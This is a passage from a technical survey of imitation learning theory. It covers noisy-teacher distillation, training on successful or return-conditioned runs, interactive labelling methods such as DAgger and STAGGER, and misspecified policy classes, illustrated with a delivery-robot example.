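Sriraman and colleagues tested the loss with small language models. They trained one network by gradient descent instead of using NAIL's weighted vote over policies. They also fitted the student directly to the noisy teacher's labels, so they didn't need $\eta$ or $\nu$. If the right token remains the most probable one, a student that always picks the most probable token doesn't reproduce the teacher's noise. Their versions, NAIL-F (forward loss) and NAIL-R (reverse loss), generate the student's training runs this way, whereas standard on-policy distillation samples tokens at random from the student.

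One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. Each of the noisy teacher's totals had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and after its first wrong total it wrote random digits. Only about 0.3% of its solutions had every total correct. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and both versions of standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. With a clean teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

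This noise is close to the theory's worst case by design, since one error ruins everything after it. It also explains why standard distillation failed even though it trained on the student's own solutions. The teacher's labels became random after any wrong total in those solutions, and random sampling produces more wrong totals. Behaviour cloning did better in tests with shorter sums and lower noise, and in some cases a little noise helped it.

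The other task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. The teacher answered 59.89% of the problems correctly when sampled at temperature 1, and 0% at temperature 4, which makes the choice of tokens far more random. The untrained student scored 9.09%.

With the temperature-1 teacher, the forward versions of NAIL and standard distillation both reached about 40%, and every on-policy method clearly beat behaviour cloning. Noise is probably not the main reason for this gap, because the small student may be unable to represent the teacher's policy. With the temperature-4 teacher, whose own answers were all wrong, behaviour cloning ended below the student's starting score. According to the paper's main text, only NAIL-R remained effective with this teacher, but according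 to the appendix, NAIL-F also rose above 9.09%.

### Fine-tuning a language model on a teacher's answers

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes off-policy distillation, in which a student trains on text the teacher has written, as the most common recipe. This is behaviour cloning, which the noisy-expert results show is risky when answers are long and one bad token can spoil the rest. If a teacher makes one such error per thousand tokens, only 0.7% of its 5,000-token answers are error-free. In such cases, having the teacher score the student's answers should need far less data. For short answers, or a teacher that rarely errs, the theory gives little reason to add this extra interaction.

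Experiments on larger models support part of this advice. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), on-policy distillation from a teacher with additional training still worked on problems the teacher had failed to solve. A teacher built with the same recipe as the student helped little, even on problems it had solved. The noise model is compatible with a teacher whose whole answers fail but whose token-by-token advice is good, but it doesn't explain why the second teacher helped so little.

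*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) casts more doubt on the mechanism. Students improved at about the same rate whether they trained on all of their runs, only on runs with noisy teacher signals, or only on runs without them. The theory predicts robustness to noisy labels, but the paper suggests that some of the improvement may not come from matching the teacher.

The theory also assumes that the teacher is as reliable in the student's states as in its own. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a large mismatch between teacher and student can turn the teacher's signal into harmful noise. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that as the student's text gets longer, it can drift away from anything the teacher would write. In that paper, training on a fixed collection of student answers gave better results than standard on-policy distillation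 for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs, and training was up to 11.4 times faster. Because the answers came from the student, this result fits the central idea of learning from the student's own states, but it suggests that the student need not generate new answers throughout training.

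## Training on successful runs or on a requested return

Demonstrations often come with a record of how each run ended, which plain behaviour cloning ignores. An engineer can use this record by training only on successful runs, or by training a policy that takes the desired result as an extra input. Both methods are common in robotics and in fine-tuning language models, but they can behave very differently in a stochastic environment.

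### Successful runs from a deterministic expert

Khardon's main theorem also keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert, a limit that Khardon removes by training only on successful runs. Let $\hat\pi$ be any policy in $\Pi$ consistent with

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

independent successful runs of a deterministic expert. By the usual counting argument, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\hat\pi$ is consistent with at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all the expert's successful runs. Any run that both policies can produce has the same probability under either, so

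$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}[\text{success and } \tau \in C(\hat\pi)] = J(\pi^\star)\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}[\tau \in C(\hat\pi) \mid \text{success}] \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,J(\pi^\star).$$

Collecting $m$ successes takes about $m/J(\pi^\star)$ recorded runs. If the delivery robot's expert succeeds 90% of the time, collecting the 1,479 successes takes about 1,643 runs, and the robot will deliver at least 85.5% of parcels. If the expert succeeds 30% of the time, collecting them takes about 4,930 runs, and the guaranteed delivery rate is 28.5%.

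This is no better than the ordinary theorem, which also gives 28.5%, since 4,930 unfiltered runs give $\varepsilon = 0.015$. But a learner trained only on successful runs may outperform the expert. If the expert fails whenever a certain fire door is shut, the successful runs never show that door shut, so the learner could do anything when it is. It might do better than the expert, but its training data contains no examples of how to succeed there.

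Filtering is more useful when errors ruin runs. Suppose the joystick slips on 5% of steps, and every slip changes the action and loses the parcel. The successful runs contain no slips, so the guarantee compares the learner with the error-free expert. If that expert would deliver 90% of parcels, the robot needs about 278,000 recorded runs, less than half of the 581,000 in the noisy-expert bound. Nobody has to know the slip rate. But if some slips are harmless, they remain in the successful runs, and there may be no consistent policy.

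### Successful runs from an expert who varies

Now suppose the recorded actions vary, either because the expert randomises or because several people made the recordings. Start with a single decision. The expert takes action $a$ with probability $\pi^\star(a)$, the action succeeds with probability $q(a)$, and $\bar q$ is the expert's overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of action $a$ among the successes is

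$$\pi_+(a) = \frac{\pi^\star(a)\,q(a)}{\bar q}.$$

A policy that copies these shares succeeds with probability

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a)\,q(a) = \frac{1}{\bar q}\sum_a \pi^\star(a)\,q(a)^2 = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[q(a)]}{\bar q},$$

where the variance is over the expert's choice of action. A variance can't be negative, so keeping only successes never lowers the expected result.

Training only on successful runs can improve a policy only slightly. If an expert tosses a fair coin to choose between a route that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 85% of the time, the better route accounts for 52.8% of the successes. A policy that copies this share delivers 90.3% of parcels, compared with 90% for the expert and 95% for a policy that always takes the better route.

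Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the result survives over many steps. Let $\pi_+$ now copy, in each state, the actions taken there in successful runs. Taking one action from $\pi_+$ and leaving the rest of the run to the expert is at least as good as letting the expert do everything, by the calculation above. This settles the last step. At the step before, what follows is already at least as good as the expert's, and the argument continues back to the start. In the notation used for stochastic experts, where $V_h(x)$ is the expert's chance of success from state $x$ and $Q_h(x,a)$ is that chance after action $a$, the new policy succeeds from $x$ with probability at least

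$$V_h(x) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q_h(x,a)]}{V_h(x)}.$$

With recordings from several people, the policy also needs to remember the run so far. Suppose half the recordings come from a driver who always turns left twice, and half from one who always turns right twice. Both always deliver, but one left and one right, in either order, lead to a dead end, and the second junction looks the same whichever way the driver turned first. Filtering removes nothing because every run succeeded. A policy without memory turns left half the time at each junction and delivers only half of the parcels. Russo therefore lets the state include the full history.

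Keeping only successful runs also selects for luck. If the only corridor to the office is open half of the time, it is open in every successful run, but the learned policy will still find it shut half of the time. This selection does no harm to $\pi_+$ itself, but it makes $\pi_+$ harder to learn from finite data, because situations that usually end in failure are rare in the filtered recordings. Let $\Delta$ be the learned policy's excess log loss per successful run, compared with $\pi_+$. The success rates of the two policies then differ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of a state's frequency when $\pi_+$ acts to its frequency in the successful recordings. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, and the bound fails in that form.) For a language model answering one fixed prompt, $M = 1$, because the only randomness is in the model's own choice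 of words. With many prompts, $M$ is larger because the correct answers over-represent the easy ones.

### Repeating the filter

Engineers often run the new policy, keep its successes and train again. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes this procedure for an agent that operates a computer. Each round starts from the same base model and trains on all verified successes so far, and a stage of reinforcement learning follows.

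Russo left open whether repeated filtering converges to a good policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does if each round copies the successes exactly. The limit is the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. In the two-route example, 20 rounds bring the robot within one percentage point of 95%, but repeated filtering cannot add a route that the first expert never took.

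Discarding failures also slows progress. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, points out that training without negative examples encourages a policy to stay close to the one that generated the data. This limits how much the policy can improve before it needs new runs.

### Asking for a return

Many tasks have graded rewards, with no natural line between success and failure. *Return-conditioned supervised learning* keeps all the runs and labels each recorded action with the *return*, the total reward of its run. The policy $\pi(a \mid x, g)$ learns to predict the action from the state $x$ and the return $g$. To use the policy, the operator sets $g$ to a high value. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in one framework, including some that use a goal instead of a return.

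The best-known example is the *decision transformer*, a neural network that takes as input the run so far and the return still to be earned. This return starts at a target set by the operator and falls by the amount of each reward received. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) finds that the network needs only the current value, and that including all the earlier ones worsens its performance.

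With unlimited data, the policy becomes

$$\pi(a \mid x, g) = \pi^\star(a \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{P}(g \mid x, a)}{\mathbb{P}(g \mid x)}.$$

Training a policy on a requested return favours actions that often produced that return, whatever those actions earn on average, so the policy can do worse than the expert when returns are graded. It can't do worse if a run can score only 0 or 1, because requesting 1 is then the same as copying the successful runs.

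Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.8, and a risky one gives 1 or 0 with equal chance. The recordings contain equal numbers of each action.

| What the policy copies | Share of safe actions | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 0.65 |
| Runs kept with probability equal to their return | 62% | 0.68 |
| Runs that returned at least 0.8 | 67% | 0.70 |
| Runs that returned exactly 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |
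| Runs that returned exactly 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

Only the risky action ever produced a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes that action. Its average return is 0.5, which is worse than imitating all the demonstrators. More data would not help, because the policy has learned the recorded frequencies correctly.

In the second row, Russo extends the success guarantee to graded rewards by treating each return as a probability of success. A run with a return of 0.8, for example, counts as a success with probability 0.8. The chance of success then equals the expected return, so the guarantee carries over. A threshold, as in the third row, can do better because it separates the actions more sharply, but it can also do worse. In Russo's simulated example with 100 actions, moderately high thresholds gave larger gains than the probabilistic labels, but very high ones selected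 actions with poor average returns and volatile results.

### When the request can be met

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which a policy earns roughly what the operator asks for. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and the learner has unlimited data. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

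- From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded runs earn the requested return.
- At every step, the next state and reward differ from their predictable values with probability at most $\zeta$.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\zeta\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

If $\zeta = 0$ and the operator asks for the best achievable return from each start, the policy is optimal. But the guarantee is weak unless the environment is almost deterministic. For a robot that can earn 100 points in 100 steps, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 5 points only if $\zeta \le 0.00004$, or about one surprise in 240 runs. The theorem allows random starting states, so a corridor blocked before the run starts doesn't count as a surprise if the robot knows about it, but a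 locked door that it can't see does.

The loss can be large even when the environment is nearly deterministic. In one of their examples, the expert takes a good action in 1% of runs and a bad action in the rest. The good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time. The two actions therefore account for equal numbers of successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks each half the time and succeeds in 50% of runs. This is much better than the expert's 2%, as the result on filtering predicts, but far below the 99% it would achieve by always taking the good action.

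Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, study a learner that repeatedly collects new runs and retrains on the results it achieved. They prove that performance is near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic, but that in some environments with more randomness, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can change performance abruptly.

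Coverage remains a problem even in deterministic environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which only very high requested returns lead to the better first action. Finding even one run with such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded runs, where $H$ is the number of steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. Methods based on *dynamic programming* avoid this because they estimate an action's value by combining single steps from different runs, so they need examples of only the individual steps. For finite data, the bound on the additional loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

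They obtain much the same bounds for plain cloning of the highest-scoring runs, but expect return-conditioning to do better when poor runs still contain useful information. Experiments in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) did not show that advantage. In robot manipulation and locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, simple networks that cloned the better runs matched or beat decision transformers.

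### Taking luck out of the request

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, identify which requests a policy can reliably meet. With unlimited data, a request is reliable exactly when, given the history and the agent's action, knowing that a run met the request doesn't help predict what happened next. A return of 1 fails this test in the safe-or-risky example because the gamble always succeeds in the runs that returned 1, but succeeds only half the time overall.

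Their fix, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over similar runs. One network sorts the runs into groups. A second uses the group label to help predict the world's next state, and training penalises the first network whenever the label improves that prediction. The label must still help to predict the agent's actions, which stops the first network from putting every run in the same group. ESPER then averages the returns in each group and trains a policy to choose actions given a requested average. In the example, the groups would be the safe runs and the risky runs, with averages of 0.8 and 0.5. The highest average available to request is now 0.8, and requesting it leads to the safe action.

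Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent scores 1 for building a tile of 128. ESPER averaged 0.81, compared with 0.57 for a decision transformer and 0.70 for a strong method based on dynamic programming. Training the decision transformer on all five million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve it. These figures come from three training runs each. ESPER also depends on a good model of how the environment responds to actions, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. The theorem assumes perfect groupings and unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations a real robot would need.

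In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to combine the best parts of different runs. One recording might show a quick route from the loading dock to the lobby, and another a quick route from the lobby to the office, although no recording shows both. Ordinary return-conditioning generally can't join them. Their method does so by requesting, at every step, the best return that any recorded run achieved from the current state. Across nine simulated locomotion datasets, this raised a simple network's total score from 524, with the best of three fixed requests, to 602. A decision transformer's total rose only from 673 to 688.

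Their proof that this method is never worse than an ordinary request relies on a result for deterministic environments. In the safe-or-risky example, the highest recorded return is 1, so the method always chooses the risky option and averages 0.5, while an ordinary request for 0.8 earns 0.8. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods in this family can fail in stochastic environments, and say that finding a theoretical solution within the family is an open problem.

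## Asking the expert to label the learner's own runs

Recorded demonstrations rarely show how to recover from the learner's mistakes, because the expert rarely makes them. An engineer can collect this missing data by running the learned policy and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". DAgger may need less of the expert's time than recording more demonstrations, depending on how much harm a single mistake does and on whether one counts labelled runs or labelled states.

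### How DAgger works

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a policy on them.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states. The robot doesn't carry out these answers.
4. Add the new state–action pairs to all the earlier data, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

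Early policies can be so poor that they spend most of a run in states a better policy would never reach. To counter this, the expert can control each step with probability $\beta_i$, which shrinks from round to round. With $\beta_i = 0.5^{i-1}$, for example, the expert controls every step of the first round, about half the steps of the second and about a quarter of the third.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. The policy was a linear function of the pixels in a small image, and a person supplied the steering. Cloning did not improve with more laps by the expert, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to get back to the middle of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles,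 because the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle and the recordings never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies reached those positions during their own runs and the expert labelled them, so the policies learned to get free.

These results are good evidence that labels can help where further demonstrations don't. But cloning probably stopped improving partly because the policy class was linear. If a linear rule could have reproduced the expert's choices, cloning should have kept improving with more data.

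### The cost of one wrong action

Suppose the robot takes one wrong action and the expert drives for the rest of the run. The *recoverability* constant $\mu$ is the most that this can cost, over all states, steps and actions. With $V_h(x)$ and $Q_h(x,a)$ as before, and a deterministic expert,

$$\mu = \max_{h,x,a}\left[V_h(x) - Q_h(x,a)\right].$$

If a wrong turn only wastes time, it might lower the chance of delivery by at most 10 percentage points, so $\mu = 0.1$. If one wrong turn can send the robot down a stairwell, $\mu$ could be close to 1.

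To see how $\mu$ limits the performance gap, let $\pi_{(h)}$ be the policy that follows the learner for the first $h$ steps and the expert afterwards. Then $\pi_{(0)}$ is the expert, $\pi_{(H)}$ is the learner, and

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[J(\pi_{(h-1)}) - J(\pi_{(h)})\right].$$

The two policies in each bracket behave identically before step $h$. At step $h$ one takes the expert's action and the other takes the learner's, and the expert finishes the run in both cases. The bracket is therefore at most $\mu$ times the probability that the learner errs at step $h$ of its own run. Adding up the steps gives

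$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H\,L_{\text{own}}(\hat\pi),$$

where $L_{\text{own}}$ is the average error rate per step in the states the learner itself reaches. DAgger controls this rate because its labels come from those states. For a finite class that contains the expert's policy, $n$ labelled runs bring $L_{\text{own}}$ down to the order of $\ln|\Pi|/n$, and the gap is at most of order

$$\mu H\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

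*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses small environments to show how recovery matters when the learner cannot remove a per-step error rate $\epsilon$. If the expert needs $k$ steps to recover, DAgger loses on the order of $kH\epsilon$, while cloning can lose $H^2\epsilon$. If recovery is impossible, every method can lose $H^2\epsilon$.

### Counting whole labelled runs

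When each step earns up to one point and $\mu = 1$, DAgger's bound grows with $H$, while the two-step bound for cloning grows with $H^2$. This difference was the main theoretical argument for interaction for a long time, until the log-loss bound gave cloning the same rate as DAgger.

Foster and colleagues' lower bound for such tasks also applies to interactive learners, even if $\mu = 1$, so no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class. In their example, the expert's labels don't make the rare starting state appear more often.

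For the delivery robot, DAgger's guarantee is weaker than cloning's, because $\mu = 0.1$ gives $\mu H = 10$, whereas $R = 1$. DAgger's bound would be better only if $\mu$ were below $R/H = 0.01$, meaning that any single mistake lowered the chance of delivery by less than one percentage point.

Part of this disadvantage comes from the algorithm that Foster and colleagues analysed. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) studies a variant called TRAGGER, which draws one policy at the start of each run, follows it to the end and has the expert label the whole run. Its gap is at most $2R(\ln|\Pi| + 2\ln(1/\delta))/n$, whatever the value of $\mu$. This matches cloning up to a constant but doesn't beat it.

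### Counting labelled states

Li and Zhang's main argument is against having the expert label whole runs. Labelling 100 states takes more work than labelling one, and neighbouring states often need much the same label. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the expert therefore labels the state at one randomly chosen step of each run, and the policy is updated before the next run.

The method is easiest to follow when every policy in the class is deterministic. STAGGER keeps all the policies that agree with every label so far. At each step of a run, it picks one of them at random and takes that policy's action. Suppose that in round $i$ a share $p_i$ of the remaining policies agrees with the expert's label. The chance of a wrong action in that state was $1 - p_i$, which is at most $\ln(1/p_i)$. The label then eliminates all but the share $p_i$. The expert's own policy always survives, so after $N$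 labels the product of these shares is at least $1/|\Pi|$, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{1}{p_i} \le \ln|\Pi|.$$

For the robot, the chances of error over all labelled states therefore add up to at most 69.3, however many labels the expert gives. Each state came at random from the learner's own run, so the average of $L_{\text{own}}$ over the rounds is about $\ln|\Pi|/N$. In deployment, the robot picks one of the $N$ rounds at random before each run and uses the mixture of policies from that round. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

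$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H\,\frac{\ln|\Pi| + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The term $2\ln(1/\delta)$ accounts for the chance that the sampled states are unrepresentative. With $2^{100}$ policies, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the bounds require the following amounts of data.

| Method | Runs | Actions supplied by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, by the Occam bound | 1,479 | 147,900 |
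| TRAGGER (every state labelled) | 3,141 | 314,100 |
| STAGGER (one state labelled per run) | 15,705 | 15,705 |

STAGGER is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In the environment they use for that bound, the state never changes during a run, so one label from a run is as informative as a hundred. The number of runs required still grows with $H$, but the expert no longer has to supply $H$ actions in each run.

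### The price of a label

A label usually costs more than a recorded action. A driver who is already steering supplies actions as a by-product, whereas an expert who is shown an isolated state has to work out what is going on. Let one label cost as much as $C$ recorded actions. The price of $N$ labels then buys $CN/H$ demonstrations, and cloning from these has a gap of order

$$\frac{RH\ln|\Pi|}{CN}.$$

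Comparing this with STAGGER's bound of $\mu H\ln|\Pi|/N$ and cancelling the common factors gives Li and Zhang's rule that labels have the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$.

For the robot, $R/\mu = 10$, or 9.4 with the exact figures in the table. If the expert needs one second per step when driving, labels are worth collecting as long as each takes less than about nine seconds. If $\mu = 0.5$, the limit falls to about two seconds. If $\mu = 1$, STAGGER needs about 157,000 labels, so cloning has the better guarantee even when a label takes no longer than a recorded action.

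The rule compares two upper bounds, so it shows which guarantee is better, not necessarily which robot performs better. Li and Zhang note that general lower bounds for the number of labelled states are still unknown. They also treat the learner's own runs as having no cost, although STAGGER runs the robot 15,705 times, at first with a poor policy. If a run without the expert costs as much as $r$ recorded actions, the condition for this robot becomes $C + r < 9.4$, which is easy to meet in a simulator but may be impossible in a busy building.

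Finally, $\mu$ is a maximum, so one stairwell can set its value for the whole building, even though the derivation needs only the average cost of the mistakes the learner actually makes. Blocking off that stairwell during training and deployment could therefore make labels worthwhile.

### Simulated walkers

Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated locomotion tasks: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the experts were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The learner was a network of the same design, which they retrained as labels arrived because listing every possible network is infeasible. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks, using half as many expert labels as cloning used recorded actions. The advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper, which are easier.

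The comparison probably overstates the benefit of interaction. The researchers gave cloning successive steps from one expert run after another, so its 1,200 recorded actions covered little more than one run, whereas STAGGER's 1,200 labels came from 1,200 different runs. Some of STAGGER's advantage may therefore come from more varied states rather than from labels on states reached through the learner's own mistakes. Cloning from single states drawn from many expert runs would distinguish the two explanations. The theory doesn't resolve this because it covers discrete actions and these tasks have continuous ones.

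TRAGGER did much worse than STAGGER on Ant and HalfCheetah. Li and Zhang attribute this to a cold start, in which early policies reach few useful states but the expert still has to label each run to the end. They suggest labelling a batch of perhaps 50 states per run as a compromise, and report that earlier work found this about as effective.

### Starting from demonstrations

WARM-STAGGER, a hybrid method, avoids the cold start by discarding every policy that disagrees with the recorded demonstrations and running STAGGER on the rest. Li and Zhang prove that its guarantee is not much worse than the better of those for cloning and STAGGER alone. For a class with shared parameters, however, the cloning part of the bound they prove may contain as much as $H\ln|\Pi|$ instead of $\ln|\Pi|$. They conjecture that this increase is avoidable.

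The hybrid can also do far better than either method, as they show with a walk along a cliff. The expert spends most of its time on the edge, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally steps onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits. The learner can leave the rest area only by taking the right action.

Cloning learns the edge quickly, but the demonstrations must cover a large share of the many slope states, or the learner ends up in the rest area and stays there. STAGGER falls off the edge early in most runs, so it gets labels for few new edge states. The hybrid learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a label for the rest area.

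The proof applies, for example, to a problem with 100 steps, 200 edge states, 32,000 slope states and 1,000 actions. With 17 demonstrations and at most three labels, the hybrid performs as well as the expert with probability above one half. Cloning with fewer than 200 demonstrations loses at least half the reward with probability at least one half, as does STAGGER with up to 1,666 labels. The 17 demonstrations contain 1,700 recorded actions, so at this size the proof shows a clear saving in expert data over cloning, but shows one over STAGGER only if labels are harder to obtain than recorded actions. The saving over STAGGER grows with the horizon.

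In the simulated walker experiments, the total budget was equivalent to 400 or 1,200 recorded actions, depending on the task. When labels and recorded actions counted equally against the budget, the hybrid performed about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When a label counted twice as much as a recorded action, a hybrid with a suitable share of demonstrations performed best overall.

### Other benefits of interaction

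The result that interaction doesn't help in whole runs assumes that one rule serves every step. If each step has its own rule, drawn from a class $\Pi_h$, Foster and colleagues prove that a log-loss version of DAgger has a gap of order

$$\mu\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\ln(|\Pi_h|H/\delta)}{n}.$$

In effect, $\mu$ replaces $R$. For a robot with a separate 100-bit rule for each step and $\mu = 0.1$, this formula gives about 15,700 labelled runs if we leave out the unknown constant. The Occam bound gives 138,700 demonstrations for the same robot.

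Interaction can also let the learner avoid copying behaviour that is complicated but unimportant. Suppose the expert chooses its first corridor by a complicated random rule, and the right response in any corridor it avoids is to turn back. The demonstrations never show turning back, so a cloned policy has to reproduce the complicated rule. A learner that can query the expert only needs to enter a wrong corridor and receive the label "back". Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem of this type in which DAgger matches the expert after a number of runs that depends only on $\delta$. Any offline method that must return a policy from $\Pi$ needs a number of runs proportional to $N$, a measure of the first rule's complexity that can be arbitrarily large.

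Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, develop this into a general result. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a model class that can represent the expert's value function $Q_h(x,a)$, which may be much simpler than the expert's policy. They prove that this assumption alone is not enough for offline methods. In simulated control tasks, OVI's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The guarantee is far too weak to use for planning, because even without constants and logarithmic factors it requires about $10^{17}$ labels for a robot whose value functions fit in 100 bits.

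A learner may also benefit from visiting states that neither it nor the expert would normally reach. Suppose two candidate rules for a robot differ only when a certain fire door is shut, which happens once in 10,000 runs. If the building has a training area with a shut fire door, the robot can drive there and ask the expert what to do. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that seeks out such a state can identify the expert's rule after a few runs, while cloning and DAgger both have to wait for the rare event. They describe their examples as somewhat contrived, so the examples show what interaction can do but not how often real tasks offer the opportunity.

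Sriraman and colleagues showed that when experts are noisy, labelling the learner's own runs can avoid an exponential dependence on the horizon. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, 2026) studies teachers who reveal only how likely they would have been to take the student's chosen action. Such answers can leave the teacher's preferred action unknown, a problem that recorded demonstrations don't have. An expert should therefore name the right action instead of just rating the learner's.

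### Choosing between demonstrations and labels

An engineer should usually begin with demonstrations and continue until the policy can complete ordinary runs, since labels on a very poor policy's runs are mostly wasted. After that, the engineer can use the failed runs to decide which data to collect. If the policy first goes wrong in situations that the expert also meets, more demonstrations will cover them. If it fails because it can't recover from small mistakes, labels on its own runs are more promising.

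The engineer can then measure $C$ by timing the expert at both jobs. To estimate how much a mistake lowers the delivery rate, the engineer can have the robot take a wrong action on purpose, hand control to the expert, and compare the delivery rate with the expert's usual one. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs with the mistake and 200 without. The estimate averages over the mistakes tried, so it may understate $\mu$. If the estimated drop multiplied by $C$ is well below $R$, the expert should spend the next hour labelling, and otherwise giving demonstrations.

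## Policy classes that do not contain the expert

The proof of the log-loss bound requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. When it isn't, the problem is *misspecified* and the proof fails. The Occam bound still covers any policy that matches every recorded run, but the learner may find no such policy. The class may be too small, for example if the expert's way of driving takes 140 bits to write down and the robot only has 100-bit candidates. The robot's body may also be unable to make the expert's movements, or the robot may lack some of the expert's observations. More demonstrations don't fix any of these problems, so the guarantee has to account for the misfit.

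### A guarantee relative to the best available policy

Suppose that the expert and all policies in $\Pi$ are deterministic. For a fixed environment, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the misfit of a policy as the probability $\rho(\pi)$ that it departs from the expert anywhere in a run. A learner can count the recorded runs in which each policy departs from the expert and return the policy with the fewest. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency strays from its probability, and the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$

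$$\rho(\hat\pi) \le \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\rho(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $2^{100}$ policies and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term falls to 0.05 at about 59,700 runs, compared with 1,479 when one of the policies matches the expert perfectly. If the best 100-bit policy departs from the expert in 2% of runs, the robot's delivery rate is at most 7 percentage points below the expert's.

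The horizon doesn't appear in this bound, and nothing multiplies the misfit. But the count is hard to minimise for a neural network, and it is of little use for policies that randomise, which can depart from the expert by chance. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, therefore look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}) \le C_{\text{apx}}\cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n).$$

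The minimum is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's runs and those of the best policy in the class. The last term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The *approximation factor* $C_{\text{apx}}$ limits how many times worse the learner's policy can be than the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data.

For a deterministic expert, the performance gap is at most $R$ times the squared distance. If the best policy in the robot's class is at a squared distance of 0.001, the eventual loss is at most 0.1 percentage points with a factor of 1, and at most 10 with a factor of 100. For an expert who randomises, the loss can be as large as the unsquared distance, so the same factors give about 3 and 32 percentage points.

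### How log loss can choose the wrong policy

A construction by Rohatgi and colleagues shows that log loss can make this factor grow with the horizon. Here is a version for the delivery robot. One run in 2,000 takes place during a fire alarm, when the expert follows a different route. In another 6.9% of runs the floor is wet. The robot can tell at the start which kind of run it is in, any wrong action loses the parcel, and the class contains only two policies:

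- Policy A copies the expert perfectly except during alarms, when it picks one of the four directions at random at every step.
- Policy B copies the expert perfectly except on wet floors, when it takes a wrong first step one time in five.

Policy A loses 0.05% of the expert's deliveries and policy B loses 1.4%. Their squared Hellinger distances from the expert are 0.001 and about 0.015.

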